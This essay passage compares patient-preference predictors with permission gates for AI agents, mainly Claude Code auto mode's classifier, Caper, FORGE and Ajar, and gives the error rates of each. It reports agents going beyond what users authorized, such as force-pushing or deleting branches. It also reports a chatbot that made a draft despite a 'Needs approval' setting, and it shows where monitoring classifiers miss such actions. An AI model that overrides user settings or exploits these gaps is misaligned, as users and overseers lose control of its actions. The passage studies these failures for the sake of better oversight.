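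This is a good objection to treating the model's output as the patient's voice. But the two cases are less distinct than it suggests, because a patient may leave many faint clues and no clear statement. Somebody has to combine those clues, and relatives' 68% accuracy gives little reason to think people do this well. A search tool could at least let relatives check the clues behind a prediction.

### What the tests measured

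In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first working predictor that used machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to try to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to appear in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

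That is barely above the 68% in the earlier review, but the review covered different questions. The comparison with partners is more informative because it involved the same people and the same decision. It shows that people don't necessarily predict their partner's wishes better than a fairly simple statistical model does. Still, the best model was wrong about nearly three people in ten.

Average accuracy doesn't show which errors a predictor makes or whether it serves some groups badly. Withholding resuscitation from someone who wanted it can't be undone, while resuscitating someone who didn't want it does a different kind of harm. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often contain too little information about the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are also less likely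 than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust.

Language models may be able to do better. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a study that simulated 1,052 people from interviews lasting about two hours each. The simulations matched the participants' answers to a social survey about 85% as closely as the participants matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. Marchegiani points out that the model had the whole interview in front of it, which is easier than learning from years of scattered messages. The participants also didn't always repeat their own answers, so the "correct" answer isn't completely fixed.

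More recently, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, reported 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The prototype takes people through scenarios, suggests treatments and points out tensions between their values. Its developers call it a "co-pilot" for patients. Agreement with such a system is harder to interpret because its suggestions may change people's preferences as well as adapt to them.

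The tests also measure something slightly different from what the predictor is supposed to find. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues say, as Enoch does, that it should identify treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused it out of weakness of will or fear, such as a fear of needles. Yet researchers mostly check predictors against the answers people give, so a predictor that correctly discounted someone's fear of needles would score worse. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly check the deeper values of a patient who can no longer speak.

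### Evidence, fallback or substitute

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three uses of a prediction as one. A prediction can be *evidence* for someone with the authority to decide, such as S's husband. It can be a *fallback* when nobody with authority can answer. Or it can be a *substitute* for asking a person who could answer. The main arguments apply very differently to each use.

| Argument | Evidence | Fallback | Substitute |
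|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction may be wrong | The person deciding can weigh it against what else they know | It needs to be better than the alternatives, not perfect | Asking could reveal the error |
| It ignores the person's reasons | Relatives can supply some of them | This counts most against predictions from population data | The person could state their reasons |
| People may trust it too much | This is the main danger | Staff may treat a weak guess as the patient's wish | Nobody may check it at all |
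| It can respect deep commitments | This favours using it | This favours using it | This favours it, but leaves sovereignty out |
| It isn't an exercise of the person's authority | Someone else exercises authority | The person can't exercise it at the time | This applies even if the prediction is perfect |

Earp and colleagues mostly defend the use of predictions as evidence. In their 2026 paper, they want the relatives and medical team to remain responsible for the decision. Critics worry that relatives would find it hard to resist a computer's definite answer, or would feel they had to justify disagreeing with it. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to explain themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that families could choose not to look at the prediction. But a relative who has seen it can't easily disregard it. Showing how uncertain the prediction is would help,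 as their 2024 paper suggests, because a language model can sound as confident about a poor inference as about a good one.

The case for falling back on a prediction is strongest when a patient has no relatives and treatment can't wait. Doing nothing is then also a decision, and refusing to use a moderately accurate prediction doesn't return the choice to the patient. Emily's assistant is seldom in this position during her flight, because most deletions can wait until she lands. The five o'clock reply is closer to the medical case. If the assistant is confident that she would want it to, sending a short message asking for more time may be easier to justify than silence, though a strict permission rule would still forbid it unless she had authorized it.

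Even supporters of medical predictors generally don't favor using one when the patient can answer. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* says that a prediction must not replace what a patient says now if the patient can take part, since records of past choices may miss a change in values. This concern is realistic, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports a review which found that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. Better prediction might reduce this problem, but it wouldn't answer the objection from sovereignty, which is that the decision belongs to the patient.

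A person can explicitly authorize an assistant to act on its predictions. Emily could tell hers, "If you're sure I'd agree, don't ask." The authority would then come from her and not from the prediction, as it does with "handle my email the way I would". Earp and colleagues' proposal to let people choose a predictor in advance works the same way. So even with a perfect predictor, defenders of permission need not require the assistant to ask about every message. It only has to ask once whether it may use the predictor, explain honestly what that covers, and make the permission easy to withdraw. For software that learns to predict which permissions a user would grant, it therefore matters greatly whether the user has agreed to let those predictions decide.

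### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that an AI should aim to satisfy anyone's preferences, however well it predicts them. They call this approach "preferentist" and say it assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible. They argue that an AI should instead follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

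One standard might require a mail assistant to ask before permanently deleting anything. The assistant wouldn't have to estimate *d* for each user, and it would still have to ask Emily even if it correctly predicted that she would say yes. Another standard might let it move obvious spam out of the inbox without specific permission, because people expect mail software to do this. Standards can also protect people other than the user. If a colleague sends Emily a confidential file by mistake, the assistant may have reason not to open it, even if Emily would give permission or already has.

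This explains some duties that neither a person's preferences nor their permission explains well, but it makes the choice of standards much more important. Emily's employer might want the assistant to keep every message, while Emily wants it to delete private ones and her correspondents want a say too. A standard that suits most users may also annoy Emily. The people who agree on the standards could let users adjust some of them, and Emily's own authorization would then again decide part of what the assistant may do.

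Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for actual negotiation, which is hard to arrange among everyone an assistant affects. If developers instead work out for themselves which standards people could accept, they face Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone, so only the reasons for a standard can support it. Those reasons may be enough to justify a rule about spam, but they don't give the people affected a say. Enoch observes that a government can be a dictatorship even if its policies fit everyone's deepest commitments.

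## How well gated designs have worked in practice

Suppose Emily tells her assistant, "If you're sure I'd agree, don't ask." The assistant may then act on its predictions, and her safety depends on how accurate they are. Several working systems answer permission requests on a user's behalf. Some predict what the user would say, some pass the question to a second model, and some turn the user's request into rules before the agent starts. Their designers want to spare users most of the questions while still checking the agent's actions.

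### Predicting the user's answer

Before language models, researchers predicted permission choices on phones and voice assistants, but only for short, fixed lists of data types. Agents keep encountering types that nobody listed, so *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a predictor built around a language model.

Researchers first asked roughly 200 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person decided 20 times whether the assistant could share a piece of data with a tool, for tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. They could answer "yes, always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never".

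The predictor learns from these answers in two ways. A language model reads one person's earlier decisions, along with facts such as their age range and how much they value privacy. A second program finds people who made similar decisions and passes on their choices. The combined predictor was right 85.1% of the time on questions kept out of its training.

Its mistakes were mostly refusals. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed, but people had allowed more than twice as many as they refused. Out of every hundred decisions, about five were wrong grants and about ten were wrong refusals.

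When the predictor acted only on its most confident decisions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, so at most 5.6 of every hundred decisions were wrong grants. If wrong grants made up the same share of these mistakes as of the predictor's mistakes overall, there would be fewer than two per hundred. But only about a quarter of requests reached this level of confidence, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

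These figures are less impressive given that a program that always says yes would have been right 69% of the time on the same data, though it would also have granted everything people had refused. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time. With between one and four earlier queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. It did badly with people whose choices varied a lot from one area of life to another, and for one of them it was right only 49% of the time.

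The test also left out the most relevant answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" as correct answers to predict, and participants chose those for about 45% of requests on average. For more than half of requests, participants wanted the assistant to ask again, and nobody tested whether the predictor could recognise those cases. If a user has said "ask me next time" and the software answers for her, it has overreached, even if it gives the answer she would have chosen.

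Matching people's answers isn't always good for them, either, because a predictor trained on those answers will learn to overshare as they do. Participants often shared data that the task didn't need, and when they wrongly thought it was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time.

### A second model as approver

Claude Code's auto mode is the most widely used gate of this sort with published error rates. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode.

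Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that needs no approval to read files or to edit files inside the project, since the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the classifier runs a second check, reasoning before it decides.

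The classifier checks the action against more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data or turning off logging, and a short list of exceptions. It also checks what the user has authorized. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under these instructions, "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of branches (separate lines of work on a project), and "can we fix this?" does not count as an order. This is close to the permission-only rule, except that a model has to apply it.

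When the classifier blocks something, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
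|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overreach through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

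Overeager actions are harder to catch than the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, where auto mode missed 11%. This may be because an overeager action is usually related to something the user did ask for, so the user has nearly always said something that resembles permission.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. An agent can give a persuasive reason for almost anything, such as claiming that the user "implicitly approved" it earlier, and a classifier that read this might accept it. Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the agent's actions, but then it blocked things that users had plainly requested, so it needs the user's messages too. Leaving out the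 agent's messages and tool results still has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

### Auto mode outside the original test

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, rating how much harm each one contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm included deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

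The comparison favours auto mode less strongly than it seems to. Users chose their own mode, and people who approve each action may be doing riskier work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what fraction of each mode's sessions it flagged. If it flagged 100 of every 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode, manual approval would have 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 and auto mode would have 7.2, which would reverse the result.

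Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode beats a careful person. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

An outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much higher error rates when requests were vague. Each of its 128 requests made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the extent of the change or its risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81% of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project. Even among the 160 actions it judged, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

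Ji and colleagues stress that their requests were unlike ordinary traffic, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's. They tested auto mode in or before April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it is protecting. Still, the test concentrated on the cases where a user most needs a gate. If the instruction says exactly what to delete, the agent is unlikely to go wrong.

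### When the command hides its effect

A classifier can fail because it lacks information about what a command will do, as can a person who sees only the command. For example, the usual command for clearing out and rebuilding a project could delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that tests a command before accepting its effects. Caper takes a snapshot of the workspace, cuts off the network, runs the command and records what changed. A model then reads a short report of the changes and decides whether they fit the user's request. If they do, Caper keeps them; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

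Of 682 tasks designed to lead an agent into doing harm, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the approver and a Z.ai model as the agent, so the auto mode figure doesn't describe the set-up Anthropic's customers use.

A second test used 102 pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands. In one task of each pair, a tool that the command ran would secretly destroy a file. An approver that read the whole conversation but had no report blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions at least once, because it couldn't tell them from the harmful ones. With the report, it blocked 1%.

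Trying an action first works only if the software can undo it. Caper could rehearse changing a folder, but not sending an email. Even when a report shows that a command deletes forty files, the approving model still has to infer from the request whether the user wanted them deleted.

### Rules worked out from the request

Another approach is to settle what the agent may do before it starts. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, and no model has to judge each action. Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 research systems they surveyed:

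| Quality | Systems | Why it matters | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low user effort | 12 | People can write ordinary sentences, or nothing at all | A model usually has to fill in what they left out |
| Formal rules | 11 | Each rule has an exact meaning | People have trouble writing them |
| Deterministic enforcement | 12 | The same rule gives the same answer every time | It enforces a mistaken rule just as reliably |

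The survey concludes that no system fully achieves all three, although it lists one, FORGE, under every heading. The underlying difficulty remains in FORGE because a language model translates rules written in ordinary language into formal ones. If a translation is wrong, FORGE consistently enforces the wrong rule.

Many plain-language rules can't be expressed as permission settings. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in plain language for Claude Code. An automatic classifier estimated that the product's built-in permission settings could express only 16.6% of them, and human checks suggested that the true share was lower. The settings can't express "never commit secrets", for example, because they can only match things like commands and file paths, not what a file contains.

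None of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement works correctly, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial products did better on that last point, but Michael and Roesner found other problems when they tried five of them in mid-2026:

- ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance.
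- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings at all.
- OpenAI's Codex had an optional automatic reviewer, but users could switch it on or off only for all tools at once.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder once they had granted it.
- The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each kind of action.

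The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its middle setting, "Needs approval", was selected for that action. The software's log recorded that no approval was required, and Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026.

Claude's inference was reasonable, since someone who asks for a draft has presumably permitted it. But the user had also chosen a setting that was supposed to make the software ask first, and the software overrode that choice based on its interpretation of the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the action altogether.

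### Whether a grant is easier to infer than a wish

Except in the Oversight Game, where the designers had marked the unsafe steps in advance, these gates depend on inference. The data-sharing predictor estimates what a user would answer, auto mode's classifier estimates what the user has authorized, and FORGE relies on a model to translate a sentence into a rule. In ordinary use nobody has marked the unsafe steps, so gates still depend on a guess about what the user means, which is also the objection to permission-only agents.

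Defenders can again reply that a grant of permission is easier to interpret and check than a wish. Its limits are also easier to enforce. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. If the agent never receives a password, it can't misuse it, however capable it is.

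*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how tightly existing systems draw these limits. Using 97 tasks from an established benchmark, the researchers asked each system about actions the task did and didn't need. Unneeded actions counted for up to 27 times as much if they were irreversible and affected other people or money. In the table, the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions appear between two lists that the researchers wrote from the benchmark's solutions.

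| Gate | Unneeded actions allowed, weighted by harm | Needed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of exact actions | 0.2% | 91% |
| Data-sharing predictor, with past decisions | 2.2% | 88% |
| Data-sharing predictor, without them | 8.1% | 96% |
| AC4A, which writes rules from the request | 11.1% | 72% |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured |
| List of tools, with no limits on their use | 35.5% | 100% |

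The exact list shows that tight limits are possible once somebody knows what the task requires, but the systems fall short at working that out. The predictor came closest when it could learn from past decisions. However, the researchers built those decisions from the correct answers to other tasks in the benchmark, which gave the predictor better information than a real user's record would.

Auto mode's figure needs careful interpretation because its designers meant it to stop dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one, and Sharma and colleagues could test it only on actions that its agent attempted. Auto mode also lowered the agent's task completion rate less than the predictor without past decisions did, by 3.4 percentage points compared with 11.3.

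One of the tasks shows why limits are hard to set in advance. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the correct new payment is 1,200, and the user has authorized only that amount without knowing what it is. AC4A writes its rule before the agent has read the notice, which is the only source of the amount, and its rule allowed a payment of 1,200 but also one of 0.

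The predictor's two sets of results give some support to the idea that what people have permitted is easier to infer than what they want. In its original study, it predicted personal choices about sharing data. Without past decisions to draw on, it allowed 30.6% of the requests that people had refused and refused about 34% of those they had allowed. In Sharma and colleagues' test, it judged whether an action fitted a request. Again without past decisions, it allowed 20.7% of the unneeded actions, counting each action equally, and refused about 4% of the needed ones. The second test also used a different language model and quite different cases, so the change in task can't explain the whole gap. No study seems to have asked the same people both what they wanted and what they had permitted, which would be a fairer test.

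A user can also check an inferred permission before the agent acts on it. *AC4A* (2026) lets a user write a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A model turns this into a formal permission, which the user can correct before it takes effect. Emily could spot a rule that covers the wrong month far more easily than an error in a model of her tastes. She still has to read the rule, however. When people in Yan's study wrote their own rules, they mostly chose "ask" and then approved the overreach.

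A request may have no single correct set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) used tables published by Google and Microsoft to look for the smallest set of permissions that would be enough for each task. About 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks had more than one such set, each allowing operations that the others did not. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

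As with permission-only agents, the defenders' reply is weakest for vague requests, such as those Ji and colleagues tested. Even then, software can keep passwords from the agent or block permanent deletion, because neither measure depends on interpreting the request correctly.
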